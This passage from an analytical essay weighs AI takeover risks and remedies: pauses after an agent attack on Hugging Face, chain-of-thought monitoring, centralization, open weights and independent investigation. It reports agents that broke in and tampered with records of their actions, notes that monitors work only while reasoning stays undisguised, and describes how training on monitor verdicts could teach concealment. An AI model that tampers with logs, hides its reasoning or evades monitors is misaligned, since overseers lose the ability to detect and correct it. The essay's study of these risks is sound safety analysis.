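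The response after the attack was much stronger. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. It also delayed the release of its Astra model, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic paused some training too, and describes the pauses as a shift for an industry that had been racing to release stronger models. These decisions count against the claim that companies will ignore every warning until it is too late.

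The pauses don't show that either company would stop for long. Both companies chose when to pause and resume, and a pause of a few weeks costs far less than the permanent halt that MIRI wants. Fortune notes that both were reportedly preparing to go public, so they had a commercial reason to look careful. A warning without a public victim might get the same treatment as the June alert.

OpenAI thinks it could have caught this attack by using other AI systems to read its agents' written reasoning. It already monitored agents this way, but not in the test. It estimates that the monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. This supports the view that carelessness is the main problem, because the remedy was available.

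Pessimists reply that the monitors would have worked only because the agents didn't hide their reasoning. METR was surprised to find that agents tampered with records of their actions but made little effort to disguise their reasoning. DeepMind warns that using a monitor's verdicts as a training signal could teach a system to conceal bad behaviour instead of giving it up. OpenAI generally avoids training on written reasoning for this purpose, but it is now training models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions. If small fixes like these are enough to solve alignment, the incident will have made later systems safer; otherwise, they could remove the visible warnings and postpone the failure until the systems are more capable.

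Cotra therefore fears that this incident could be the last clear warning. Her argument holds only if future agents are better at hiding their behavior than monitors are at detecting it. The incident provides no evidence about that, because these agents were hardly trying to deceive people.

### Remedies that conflict

Some measures that reduce one kind of risk increase another. Combining the leading AI projects into one would ease the race between them and leave more time for safety. It would also mean fewer chances for something to go wrong. In the earlier example of 20 developers, each with an independent 5 percent chance of releasing a system that disempowers humanity, having only three developers would cut the total risk from 64 to 14 percent. But whoever controlled a combined project would have exclusive access to powerful AI, which makes a coup easier.

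The strongest objection to centralization as a way to end racing is that it may only replace a race between companies with one between countries. If one country combined its companies, a rival might see this as a national weapons programme and speed up its own. Centralization also helps less if developers use similar methods. If all 20 systems would fail for the same reason, the total risk is 5 percent however many developers there are, and even a small increase in the risk of a coup would outweigh the gain.

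People who favour centralization can answer that a combined project could use the safeguards against coups described earlier, such as joint control by several governments. One project might also be easier to inspect than 20.

When a developer openly releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can run or modify the model. This makes a coup harder because nobody has exclusive access to that model. But it also weakens defences against misuse, because most of DeepMind's require the developer to stay in control. DeepMind plans to restrict dangerous abilities to approved users, watch for suspicious requests and protect the weights from theft. Someone who has the weights can avoid the first two measures, and protecting the weights from theft no longer helps once they are public.

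The case against open release is strongest where attack is easier than defence. If a published model could help design a new disease, the developer couldn't recall the model, and vaccines might take months. In cybersecurity the balance is less clear, because defenders can use the same model to find and repair weaknesses. DeepMind recommends this use of AI to protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI also expects other developers' models, including open ones, to soon have abilities similar to its agents', so keeping one company's model private may only allow more time to prepare.

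Open release may also do less to spread power than its supporters hope. Even if everyone had the same model, a company with a million times as much computing power could run many more copies of it, so coup plotters could still have a far larger workforce than their opponents. The opponents would still be better off than without the model, and independent researchers could search the model for hidden loyalties.

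Alignment research has a different limitation. It could succeed completely and still do little to prevent gradual disempowerment, which in Kulveit and colleagues' model can happen even if no AI disobeys anyone.

The best objection is that aligned AI could help people solve the political problem. DeepMind adds that methods for aligning a model to any chosen target would let governments require companies to follow rules that are hard to state precisely, such as not undermining democratic control. That is a real benefit, but it depends on governments wanting such rules. If officials no longer depended on citizens' work and taxes, the same methods could make AI serve the officials more reliably.

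Efforts to prevent a takeover can add to people's dependence on AI. The Hugging Face incident produced more material than METR's small team could read, so the team relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. The copies wrote over a thousand pages of analysis. One missed a large amount of data while drafting a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of records. METR saw no sign of deliberate deception but wasn't confident that it would have noticed any. OpenAI eventually wants automated systems to shut down dangerous activity without waiting for a person.

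This is close to Christiano's first story, in which people need AI to tell them whether their other AI systems are working. It isn't yet a loss of control, since METR's researchers found some of the errors and could have checked more with extra time. Refusing such help would also be risky, because a system that works much faster than people do could cause damage before they had reviewed any of its work. The conflict becomes serious if people can no longer check samples of the work themselves.

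Independent investigation creates fewer of these conflicts. METR wants outside experts to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and examine their training data. That access could reveal whether a model is secretly loyal to a company's leaders or has a misaligned goal, without giving the investigators control of the company. Such investigations would do little about competition or unemployment, and their independence has limits. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, but OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report, and METR couldn't run the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it.
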